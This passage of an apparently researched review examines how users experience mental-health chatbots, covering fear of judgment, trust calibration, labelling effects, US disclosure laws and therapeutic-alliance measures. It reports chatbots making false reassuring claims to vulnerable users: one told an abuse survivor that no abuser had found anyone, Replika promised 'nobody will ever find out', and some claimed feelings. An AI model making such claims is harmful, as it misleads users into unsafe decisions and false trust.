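| Watching or taking part | A chatbot seems more judgmental to onlookers than to the person talking to it. | Randomly assign people to have a conversation or to watch a recording of one. |
| Screening or sharing | A chatbot seems more judgmental when it is assessing someone than when it is only listening. | Give everyone the same agent, but tell half of them that it will produce an assessment. |
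| Hasty or disapproving | In one and the same conversation, a machine seems less disapproving than a human but quicker to conclude. | Ask separate questions about disapproval and haste. |
| Professional or stranger | A machine seems less judgmental than a stranger, but not less than a therapist. | Keep the replies the same and vary whether the human is introduced as a therapist or a member of the public. |

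Taking part in a conversation cannot have produced the 1.32-point gap in Shi's study, because participants rated how much judgment they expected before they had talked to anybody. At most, it mattered that they had a painful experience of their own in mind, whereas Raimi's participants were looking at somebody else's troubles.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine themselves as the patient in a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor online or a chatbot. The script was the same each time and ended with a question about whether the patient ever saw or heard things that others did not. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot. Their willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor online and 3.85 with the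 chatbot.

The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so this result is only weak support for Raimi's team. Most of those assigned to the online doctor also seem to have doubted that he was human. Their average answer to whether they had been chatting with a machine was 5.12 out of 7, on the "agree" side of the scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people prefer to confide face to face than that they prefer a human to a machine when both are on a screen.

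An older experiment is evidence against the idea that screening makes a machine seem judgmental. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated on-screen interviewer that asked health-screening questions. They told half of the participants that the interviewer was automated, and the other half that it was controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Among the 154 people analysed, those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a human actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either.

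The researchers left out people who did not believe what they had been told, which may have made the two groups less alike. Even so, the people in this experiment were being screened, as in Raimi's scenario, and were more at ease with the machine. They were taking part rather than watching, so the result is compatible with the first explanation in the table. But people who take part do not always respond better to a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which the label had the opposite effect. Disclosure is an imperfect guide to how judged people feel, however, since they may tell a machine less because they see no point in telling it, rather than because they fear its judgment.

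The two meanings of "judgmental" explain more of the conflict. Shi and colleagues measured judgment with questions about disapproval, asking whether people could be open and honest and whether they would worry about the impression they made. Their questionnaire also included "I will feel heard and validated", but they counted it towards emotional support, where people expected the human to do better. Raimi's interviewees said they found the chatbot judgmental because it didn't make them feel this way. The two teams' participants therefore largely agree that a human is better at making someone feel heard, and much of the disagreement is about which word to use for it. This doesn't explain the whole conflict, because Alsaad and colleagues asked about feeling constrained, which is closer to disapproval, and the chatbot had no advantage there.

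The remaining possible explanation is who the machine was compared with. Raimi's and Alsaad's teams compared a chatbot with a professional, and it did worse or no better. Shi's team compared the machine with a stranger and Gratch's with an unseen operator, and it did better. The explanation is plausible because most people would expect a therapist to have heard worse and to be trained not to show judgment. The four studies differ in too many other ways to prove it, but a designer who has read that people feel less judged by AI should check who the AI was compared with.

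Some people feel judged by therapists. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, analysed written answers from 395 users of Ash, a support agent made by the company that employs two of the four researchers. The 74 users who mentioned shame, stigma or fear of judgment as an obstacle to therapy rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than other users did. The difference was 0.62 points among people who had seen a mental health professional and 0.03 among those who had not.

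These findings do not establish that a bad experience of being judged leads people to software, because the researchers asked the two groups different questions. They asked people who had never been to therapy why they had not gone, and invited the rest to share any other thoughts about professionals they had seen. A person who brings up shame unprompted may feel it more strongly. Users who mentioned shame also did not use Ash more often than the others.

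One experiment could test most of the table. Researchers would give people live conversations with the same kind of replies, as Gratch's team did, and tell them at random that their partner was an AI, a stranger or a therapist. Afterwards they would ask, "Did your partner think less of you?" and "Did your partner reach a conclusion before understanding you?" None of these teams has done this. On present evidence, it is most likely that people fear disapproval less from a machine than from a stranger, that this advantage is small or absent when the comparison is with a trusted professional, and that many people doubt a machine will understand them well enough to be fair.

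### What follows for a designer

An agent that opens with "This is a judgment-free space" offers protection from disapproval but does not help a user who fears being misread, and a quick answer after that opening will confirm the fear. TechTarget reports that Raimi advises dropping phrases such as "I know how you feel" and having the agent admit that it has not lived through what the user describes, then offer a possible solution based on other people's experience. The admission is honest and consistent with Rogers's demand for genuineness, but going straight on to a solution repeats the rush that the interviewees complained about.

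Reflective listening would suit these users better than a quick solution. A sympathetic reply can also hurry past a problem. One interviewee in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration but did nothing about its cause, which came across as "skipping over the issue".

Fear of judgment may not be the main reason people turn to an agent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 Americans with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person, selected by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Someone can feel this way and still be quite sure that their friends would not judge them. Worry about "judgment or misunderstanding" came next, but that wording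 combines the two fears that a designer most needs to tell apart. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, 26% said they had not wanted to burden another human.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rate the importance of seven qualities in an agent's replies. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, averaging 4.46 out of 5, and respectful pushback scored 4.21. Emotional warmth came last but still averaged 3.99. Four in five participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received more of them also reported more bad outcomes after their conversations. The survey cannot show that the replies caused these outcomes, but it suggests that generic replies do more than annoy people.

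When a machine reduces the fear of disapproval, it may be because nobody seems to be watching. Gratch's participants were more guarded when they thought a colleague could see and hear them, even though the figure on the screen was the same. An agent that passes transcripts to a clinic would mislead users if it let them think nobody was watching, but telling them about the clinic will make them somewhat more guarded. People nearby matter too. In *Early psychosis service user views on digital remote monitoring*, one patient felt less judged by a symptom-tracking app "because it wasn't a person", while another was embarrassed to answer its questions with others around. Small type and a plain screen may help such a user more than a kinder greeting, because they make the questions harder for others to notice.

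A language model can also produce disapproving text, whatever its persona. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models produced negative judgments about people with borderline personality disorder or substance use problems. Designers therefore have to test for disapproving output.

Chen and colleagues mainly argue that people who tell a machine more have not necessarily become less afraid of telling anyone else. They call this buffering, meaning that the agent spares users from stigma for the moment but leaves the stigma unchanged. Shi's results give a reason to take this seriously, because people who talked to a stranger learned that their fears were exaggerated, while people who talked only to the AI had no chance to learn this. An agent that advertises itself with "Unlike people, I'll never judge you" encourages a partly false belief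 that may keep users from confiding in a friend who would have listened.

A service that can afford both should let people choose between an agent and a human. In Shi's experiments, people who wanted the AI clearly did better with it. Those who wanted a human did not find the AI worse than an untrained stranger, but that is weak evidence of how they would feel if a clinic gave them an agent instead of a therapist.

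## Why do users trust an agent with their feelings, and when is that trust justified?

Many studies of AI use a definition from management research, in which trust is a willingness to make yourself vulnerable to another party because you expect it to behave well. Someone who tells an agent about a panic attack is vulnerable to bad advice, to a careless reply that hurts, and to misuse of what they wrote by the company that runs the agent.

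Trust in an agent's competence, which researchers also call cognitive trust, means expecting its replies to be accurate and useful, while emotional trust means feeling safe opening up to it. Users can have one without the other. Someone might confess a shameful habit to an agent but ignore its medical advice, or learn a breathing exercise from it without telling it anything personal. An accepting manner can make people feel safe, but it doesn't make the agent's replies more likely to be correct.

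### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do reliably. Suppose a user asks for help with a short, friendly message to a friend who has gone quiet, and she accepts nine out of ten of the agent's drafts without question. If nine in ten of the drafts are good, her trust is about right.

She then asks whether her friend hates her. Suppose the agent is right about such things six times in ten, because it knows only what she has typed. If she still accepts nine out of ten answers and cannot tell the good ones from the bad, four in ten of those she accepts will be wrong. She trusts the agent as much as before, but that is now too much. The agent uses the same warm, fluent tone for both requests, so she cannot tell from its tone that the second answer is less reliable.

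Whether trust is justified also depends on the stakes. An agent that is right nine times in ten is good enough for drafting a text message, but not for deciding whether to stop taking an antidepressant. Trust can be too low as well, for example if a user in danger ignores a correct crisis number because it came from a machine.

### How researchers measure trust

Most studies use questionnaires to measure trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) measured it by how far people agreed with four statements, including "The chatbot provides credible information" and "Overall, I trust the chatbot". The answers give a general impression at one moment, but they do not show whether trust is calibrated, because the statements mention no particular task and nobody compared the answers with how the chatbot had performed. The statement closest to emotional trust,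 "I feel safe sharing my emotions with the chatbot", counted towards a separate privacy score.

Other researchers look at what people disclose, but this is a poor measure of emotional trust. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) found this when they interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most thought AI could not share their feelings or care about them, but they still told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help. People may also disclose a lot because they have nobody else to tell or have not thought about where their words go.

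Following advice is closer to the definition of trust, because people who act on advice bear the consequences. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a single 20-minute conversation, even on high-stakes decisions. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had made no measurable difference to their well-being. However, people also follow advice that is easy or matches what they already meant to do. To judge whether their trust was justified, researchers would need to know which advice was good and whether people followed it more often than bad advice.

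### Which impressions go with trust

To find out what trusting users think of their chatbots, Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands in November 2025. They analysed answers from 1,343 people who had used a chatbot for emotional support. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and infers each quality, such as trust, from the answers to several questions.

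The researchers had planned to treat understanding feelings, sharing feelings and seeming human as three separate qualities, but merged them into one, humanlikeness, because the answers were so closely correlated. Personalisation covered whether the chatbot remembered details, adapted to the user's preferences and tailored its suggestions. Perceived bias covered whether it made prejudiced assumptions, for instance about gender or religion.

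| Impression of the chatbot | Link with trust | Link with perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Personalisation | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Perceived bias | −0.11 | −0.30 |

These coefficients are standardised, so if one user rates privacy one standard deviation higher than another does, and their other three ratings are the same, the model predicts that the first user's trust will be 0.49 standard deviations higher. Trust and perceived benefits in turn predict how much people say they use chatbots for support, with coefficients of 0.35 and 0.48. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the two products gives the overall link between an impression and use. For personalisation this is 0.26 × 0.35 + 0.31 × 0.48, or about 0.24, slightly higher than for privacy and well above the 0.18 for humanlikeness.

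For designers, this suggests that a human manner matters less for trust than good handling of data and replies that fit the person. The link between trust and privacy is probably inflated, though, because one of the privacy statements, "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", itself measures trust. The survey was also done only once, so it cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Most importantly for calibration, the model does not measure whether the chatbot's advice was good. A tailored reply shows that the chatbot used what the person told it, but not that its advice is right.

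The links also varied between groups of countries. Humanlikeness was linked to trust most strongly in Britain and the United States (0.30), less strongly in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.14), and not significantly in Spain and Italy. Personalisation was linked to trust most strongly in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.47), and not significantly in Britain and the United States. Perceived bias was linked to lower trust only in Spain and Italy.

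Privacy seemed to matter more for women's trust than for men's (0.52 against 0.37). However, the paper reports 681 women and 660 men in one table and the reverse in another, so the gender labels may be swapped.

Among people aged 45 and over, and among those without a college degree, trust did not significantly predict use after controlling for perceived benefits. The same was true of people who rated their own social status as low, but the researchers call that result tentative. They worry that these groups may be more exposed to harm because they use chatbots without working out how far to trust them. That may be so, but people can also use a chatbot because it is free and always available while doubting many of its answers, which is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool.

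### How trust grows

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Most were young and lived in Britain, and none were taking medication for their mental health. They kept diaries for two weeks and gave interviews, and 22 of them shared a total of 75 chats.

Several users had started out sceptical. Nine described how they first used a chatbot for other things and drifted into using it for emotional support. Eleven came to trust it more by checking its information, for example against what a doctor had told them. Seventeen learned to shape its replies by giving feedback or rewriting their instructions, and one wrote, "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Eleven said that using the chatbot later became a habit or that they came to feel close to it.

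Users have good reason to trust a chatbot's competence if they have checked its answers against a doctor's and found that they match, at least on similar questions. Having shaped its replies by changing the prompt is a weaker reason. One participant felt "unseen" by a chatbot, changed the prompt and felt "more seen" the next time. The new prompt may have produced better support, or only replies that the participant liked more, and people tend to like flattering replies. Volpato and colleagues warn that familiarity can feel like trust even when a person has never weighed the benefits and risks of relying on something.

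Most participants said they stayed in control of the conversation and judged the replies for themselves. Thirteen worried about misleading or inappropriate answers, and 12 about flattery, addiction or isolation. These worries are justified, but the study did not test how well people could spot a bad reply. Replies about your own feelings or someone else's motives are also the hardest to check, because there is often no doctor or reference book to compare them with.

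In the chats, the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' averaged 38. The chatbot presented its solutions with great confidence in 11 participants' chats, in one case as an "Objective Evaluation". In eight participants' chats, it claimed to be present or to have feelings.

One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative who knew their address, and was afraid the relative would come after them. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that no abuser had found or harassed any of them. It had no such experience, and the participant could not check the claim. Someone who had grown to trust the chatbot over months of harmless conversations might well have believed it and taken fewer precautions.

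### What professionals made of two chatbots

Mental health professionals can notice failures that a user would miss. For *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan asked eight people working in the field to try Wysa and the companion app Replika in the summer of 2023. The eight had less than two years' experience on average and included trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists and crisis-line volunteers. Each played a client like those they met at work.

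They then completed a standard questionnaire about trust in automated systems. Among the seven who finished it for both apps, the average score was 42.7 for Wysa and 38.9 for Replika, which Moylan describes as medium to low. The difference between the apps was not significant (p = 0.48), but with seven people, only a very large difference would have been.

The interviews are more informative. When a social worker playing a client said she was being abused, Wysa suggested a grounding exercise. Replika told her that "nobody will ever find out" about their messages, although abusers often search their victims' phones. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, a sense of privacy was the strongest predictor of trust, and a promise like Replika's could make users feel their messages are private without making them any safer. The professionals also saw some good responses, such as Wysa telling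 one of them to go elsewhere for a diagnosis.

Both apps were 2023 versions, so the study is weak evidence about current agents. It also does not contradict the more favourable accounts in *Generative Confidants*, because the professionals tested the apps on suicidal thoughts, abuse and homelessness, while many of the diaries were about stress, procrastination and arguments. Low trust may be justified for the first kind of problem and moderate trust for the second.

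### The labelling effect

People often rate a reply lower when they know a machine wrote it. *AI Aversion?* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2026) tested this with 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21. The study used 36 questions that young people had sent to a public advice service, the health professionals' published answers, and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Each participant read two of the questions with both answers. About half of the participants learned who had written each answer, while the rest learned only that the answers came from an online help service.

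| Whose answers participants recommended | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's | 39% | 24% |
| The health professional's | 27% | 46% |
| Both | 34% | 31% |

When the source was hidden, participants also rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant, clear and useful than the professionals', and better at making the person feel heard. This advantage disappeared when the source was shown, and participants then rated the professionals higher for making the person feel heard. In written comments, the share of participants who complained that a ChatGPT answer was too general rose from 7% with the source hidden to 19% with it shown, although the set of answers was the same.

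The experiment labelled both answers at once, so it cannot separate dislike of AI from respect for health professionals. A reader who sees the label "health professional" learns that the writer has training and is accountable to someone. An experiment that labelled the human answers "written by a member of the public" might have found a much smaller effect.

Other results are mixed. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. They told some participants that all the advice came from humans, others that it all came from AI, and the rest nothing about its source. In the first of two experiments, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 when labelled as human and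 3.91 when labelled as AI, but the overall effect of the labels (p = 0.038) did not meet the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01.

This experiment may have underestimated the labelling effect. The researchers picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and participants judged advice meant for somebody else. The researchers also excluded 288 people who could not correctly recall their instructions, which suggests that many had barely noticed the label.

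The effect may be larger when people receive a reply to their own troubles. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people shared an emotional experience and got a reply labelled as human or AI. They felt less empathy from replies labelled as AI, mainly because they doubted that the writer shared their feelings or cared. When offered a choice, they were willing to wait considerably longer for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from AI. In experiments by Raimi's team, a chatbot label likewise made the same words seem more judgmental.

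People can reasonably rate a reply lower because it is labelled as written by a machine. A sympathetic message from a person is evidence that somebody read your words and took the trouble to answer, and an identical message from a machine is not. For a factual question, such as how long a panic attack usually lasts, the label should matter only as evidence of how likely the answer is to be right.

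People can also prefer a language model's answers and still want help from a human therapist. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to questions from an online forum, without saying that AI had written some of them. Both groups generally rated the language models' answers higher than the therapists', including for being supportive and respectful. But when the researchers asked the public whom they would turn to for help, 74% preferred a human therapist (the paper also gives 76%), about 16% had no preference, and 9% moderately preferred a language model.

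These findings are compatible because the therapists had written short answers to strangers on a public forum, which is not how they treat patients. People choosing a therapist also want someone who will remember them, notice when they are getting worse and take responsibility for mistakes. Still, more than 40% of the public said they were likely to ask a language model mental health questions. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend one to patients, even for general information. The 24 students interviewed in *Mental health management as a social endeavour* (Bowman, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) took a similar view to the public. They saw agents as a possible complement to human support but worried that agents might replace it.

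### What an agent must disclose

The labelling effect gives companies a commercial reason to keep quiet about what their agents are. In 2025, four American states passed laws that limit this or restrict who may offer therapy, and all had taken effect by January 2026. The table gives the main rules as passed, though they may have been amended since.

| State | Which agents or services | Main rule |
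|---|---|---|
| Utah | Chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. |
| New York | AI companions that remember users and hold personal conversations with them | The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. |
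| California | Companion chatbots | The operator must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind users it knows to be minors every three hours. |
| California (separate law) | AI systems in general | Neither the system nor its advertising may imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. |
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for support tasks such as paperwork, but not to talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions by itself. |

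Illinois has the strictest law. An app that calls itself an AI therapist is unlawful there even if every screen carries a notice that it is software. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so the way a company describes its product matters a great deal. In California, a persona called "Dr Anna, your licensed counsellor" would break the rule on implied licences, but a "wellness coach" might not. Users can also give a chatbot the role of therapist themselves. Three participants in *Generative Confidants* had looked for prompts or platforms that would make a chatbot respond like a psychotherapist.

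None of the studies described here tested whether such disclosures help users calibrate their trust, and there is reason to doubt that they help much. Most of the people interviewed by Cao and colleagues and by Volpato and colleagues knew they were talking to a machine and confided in it anyway. The survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues originally asked whether the chatbot "clearly informs me that it is a program and not a human", and the answers were almost unrelated to how humanlike people found it.

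The labelling experiments show that disclosure can lower people's opinion of a reply, but lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated. Suppose users accept 80% of an agent's good replies and 60% of its bad ones. If a reminder that it is AI cuts these figures to 60% and 40%, users avoid some bad advice but miss an equal share of good advice, and they are no better at telling the two apart. A disclosure that improved calibration would reduce acceptance of bad replies while keeping acceptance of good ones near 80%.

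To help users judge which replies to trust, a disclosure would probably have to be about the request rather than the agent's identity. If a user asks whether her friend hates her, "I can help you write to her, but I can't tell what she thinks" is more useful to her than "I am an AI". Researchers could test this by showing people a mix of good and bad replies, randomly varying the disclosure, and recording which replies they act on.

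## Can a person form a therapeutic alliance with software?

Psychotherapists use the term therapeutic alliance (or working alliance) for a relationship in which client and therapist have a bond and agree on the work. A user can trust an agent with her feelings but have no idea what the two of them are working towards. Makers of agents have borrowed the term and its questionnaires, and have reported that people form alliances with apps within days. Whether those reports are right depends largely on whether an alliance is something one person feels or something two parties do together.

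### Goals, tasks and bonds

The standard account is Bordin's (1979) *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, which describes three features of an alliance: agreement on goals, the assignment of tasks, and a bond. Suppose the woman whose friend has gone quiet sees a cognitive behavioural therapist. She wants her friend back, which no therapist can promise, so their agreed goal might be to get through a silence without assuming the worst. Her task might be to write down each frightening thought and check it against the evidence. The bond makes her willing to show the therapist what she has written.

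Bordin thought that different therapies need different kinds of bond. A therapist who gives a client a form for recording assertive and submissive acts builds a different bond from one who shares personal feelings, though not necessarily a weaker or stronger one. Bordin expected success to depend more on the strength of the alliance than on the type of therapy, but he had little direct evidence for this in 1979.

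*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome, roughly as much as a therapist's empathy does. If alliance and outcome both follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. When researchers measure the alliance early in treatment, it accounts for only about 5% of the variation, according to *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022).

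As with empathy, some of this link may exist because clients were already improving. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about whether the alliance is only a by-product of what clients bring to therapy or of other things that happen there. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who on average build better alliances also get somewhat better results, which supports a causal role. Differences between individual clients can't easily explain this finding, although these therapists may also be good at other things.

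Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 analysis also covered 23 samples of people who had therapy online or by phone, and the correlation was almost the same (0.275). We can learn little from this about conversational agents, because the treatments were mostly structured online CBT courses, and some involved a human therapist by phone or video.

### Putting the app's name in place of the therapist's

Most recent studies measure the alliance with some version of the Working Alliance Inventory. In the short version, clients rate 12 statements from 1 to 5, with four statements for each of Bordin's features. To use it with an agent, researchers have usually replaced the word "therapist" with the agent's name. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) did this for Woebot in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, and Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) did it for Wysa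 in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. The table paraphrases the statements and gives the average ratings.

| Feature | Statement, paraphrased | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | I see more clearly how I could change. | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Task | Our work shows me my problem in a new light. | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Task | What I do here will help me make the changes I want. | 3.28 | 3.62 |
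| Task | We are going about my problem in the right way. | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Goal | We set the goals together. | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Goal | We have both agreed to the goals we are pursuing. | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| Goal | We agree on what I most need to work on. | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Goal | We both understand which changes would do me good. | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| Bond | The agent likes me. | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Bond | There is respect on both sides. | 4.20 | 4.40 |
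| Bond | The agent appreciates me. | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Bond | The agent cares about me even if it disapproves of something I do. | 3.54 | 3.86 |

Some of these statements are easier to interpret than others after the change of name. A user can judge whether she sees more clearly how to change, whether she has been talking to a person or to software. The conversation record can also partly show whether she and Woebot set the goals together, and Woebot's users gave that statement one of their lowest ratings. But nobody has shown that Woebot can like or respect anyone, so a 4 for mutual respect is hard to interpret. The user may believe that Woebot respects her, or she may mean that its messages are polite, or that she respects it and is willing to overlook whether it respects her.

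Awkward wording can also influence the answers. Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory* that a statement about mutual respect between a program and its user may lead people to treat the program as human or assume an emotional connection that isn't there.

For both agents, mutual respect got the highest rating and clarity about how to change got the lowest. This fits the psychotherapy researcher Lester Luborsky's 1976 proposal that an alliance develops in two phases. Clients first see the therapist as warm and capable of helping, and later come to believe in the work itself and share responsibility for it. People who had used Woebot or Wysa for a few days seem to have been mostly in the earlier phase.

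### The Woebot and Wysa studies

Darcy and colleagues, who worked for Woebot Health, invited new users to fill in the inventory three to five days after registering, during two periods between November 2019 and August 2020. They analysed responses from the 36,070 of 177,212 eligible people (about one in five) who completed it and a short depression questionnaire within five days of first using the app. The average score on the four bond statements was 3.84. Bond scores were almost unrelated to depression scores (a correlation of −0.04), so people with more symptoms reported about as strong a bond with Woebot as people with fewer.

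Beatty and colleagues, some of whom worked for Wysa's maker, ran a similar study in December 2021. They invited 67,215 new users and ended up with 1,205 participants (under 2%), partly because they included only people who screened positive for anxiety or depression. The average bond score was 3.98. Three days later, 226 of them answered again and averaged 4.05. The change was not statistically significant, though the paper's summary presents it as an improvement. The people who answered again were also probably the ones who liked Wysa most.

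Both teams compared their results with published scores for human therapy. The average bond score was 4.0 in a study of 88 outpatients in individual therapy and 3.8 in a study of group CBT. The apps' scores are very close to these, but several problems weaken the comparison. The group CBT figure comes from only 26 people, who were being treated for chronic tinnitus. The cut-off of 3.45 that both teams used to call a bond "high" comes from the same trial. Most of the therapy clients had known their therapist for weeks, while the app users had known the app for days. Both teams also compared only the bond, the feature on which the apps scored best.

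The users who answered had chosen the app themselves and were still opening it several days later. In both studies the agent asked users the questions in the chat, rather like a therapist reading out the questionnaire and waiting for the answers. If Bordin was right that bonds differ in kind, similar scores do not mean similar relationships. A user might honestly give a 4 both to a friendly app that checks her mood for five minutes a day and to a therapist who knows a secret she has told no one else.

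Users' own words suggest that many felt some connection to the software. Beatty and colleagues searched the conversations for keywords and found that 212 users had expressed gratitude and 87 had addressed Wysa as if it were a person. One told it, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems". Gratitude alone is weak evidence, since many people thank software out of habit. In the 2017 Woebot trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, some participants called the agent "he" or "a friend", even though its makers had given it a robotic name to stress that it wasn't human.

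Woebot and Wysa were both rule-based at the time, so these studies are now mainly of historical interest. Nearby's *Therapeutic Alliance with an AI Therapist* (2026), a vendor's article, describes a 2025 survey in which 527 users of the chatbot Clare gave a similar average score, 3.76 on the whole inventory. Scores were higher among lonelier users (a correlation of 0.25) and among those with more symptoms of anxiety or depression (0.37). If this holds elsewhere, an alliance score may partly measure how much a person needs someone to talk to, as well as what the agent is like.

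### Scales made for digital care

Some researchers have written new questionnaires instead of swapping a word. The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) adapts a scale from psychotherapy by dropping statements that make no sense for an app and adding others. It has 25 statements, rated from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They cover five dimensions:

- Bond is how accepting, friendly and supportive the app seems.
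- Partnership is how far users feel they are working together with it.
- Confidence is whether they think it is competent and expect it to help.
- Openness is whether they can disclose personal things without fear of judgment or embarrassment.
- Client initiative is whether they take responsibility for their own progress.

Openness and client initiative are the most useful additions for an empathic agent. A designer could find out whether an accepting manner makes people more open, and whether it also makes them take less initiative. The total score would not show this, because it averages all five.

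Snipes, Dorner-Ciossek and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment and Maintenance of a Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, used the mARM in two small studies of an app for people with schizophrenia who had lost motivation and pleasure. Average scores after three weeks were 5.16 and 5.36. One study continued to seven weeks, when the average was 5.48, so the alliance did not weaken. Retention was high, with 46 of 49 people finishing one study and 43 of 50 the other. However, the companies developing the app ran the studies, staff helped participants set it up in person, and participants could earn up to $465 or $735, depending on the study. The above-neutral scores show that participants thought well of the app, but without a comparison group, the studies can't show whether they would have rated a good leaflet just as highly.

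The eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory departs further from the human model of alliance, keeping Bordin's three features but adding three that its developers consider specific to digital programs. Sense of relatedness is how connected users feel to a character in the program, the program as a whole or its community. Application-induced accountability is whether the program makes them feel responsible for keeping up the work. Perceived emotional investment is how much succeeding or failing matters to them.

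Ashur and colleagues, who include the scale's developers, tested whether people mention these things unprompted. They interviewed 16 parents who had used an automated course on handling young children's behaviour, and collected written comments from 64. Neither the interviewer nor the parents knew the research was about an alliance. In the written comments, 80% of parents mentioned the tasks, 58% relatedness, 33% accountability, 11% goals and 6% emotional investment. Nobody mentioned a bond with the program.

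The absence of a bond is not very surprising, because the researchers had not asked about a relationship and the program was a course with videos rather than a conversational agent. Still, the absence suggests that people asked to rate how much an app cares about them may express a bond that they would never have brought up. The interviews also show that "relatedness" can mean feeling connected to people through the software. One parent felt able to relate to the team that had created the program, and another to the presenter in the videos. Woebot's users, by contrast, had talked about Woebot itself.

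### How relationships with agents develop

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, followed 26 university students for four weeks in 2022 and 2023, because a questionnaire completed in the first week cannot show how a relationship starts, changes or fails to appear. Each student used Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two. The students saved screenshots and made notes at moments that mattered emotionally, and discussed these with a researcher every week.

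The researchers sorted participants' accounts into three groups: a bond, meaning a clear emotional connection; a "light bond", which was tentative or partial; and no bond. Eighteen of the 26 participants reported a bond or a light bond with at least one of the agents. These 18 included people with lower and higher well-being, so participants did not have to be having a hard time to form one.

Whether a bond formed depended a lot on the match between the person and the agent. Wysa mostly acted as a listener, let users type freely and waited for them to choose a topic. Woebot acted more like a coach. It introduced topics, gave advice and usually made users pick from preset replies. Participants differed in whether they wanted to lead the conversation or have the agent lead, how they liked to express themselves, and how much care they expected from a chatbot. The other themes were whether the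 advice worked, whether the agent talked informally, and whether the conversation felt private and free of judgment.

This study describes what a bond with an agent is like better than any of the questionnaire scores do, but it is poor evidence of how common such bonds are, because all the participants had volunteered out of interest in mental health chatbots and weekly interviews about a relationship may encourage people to perceive one.

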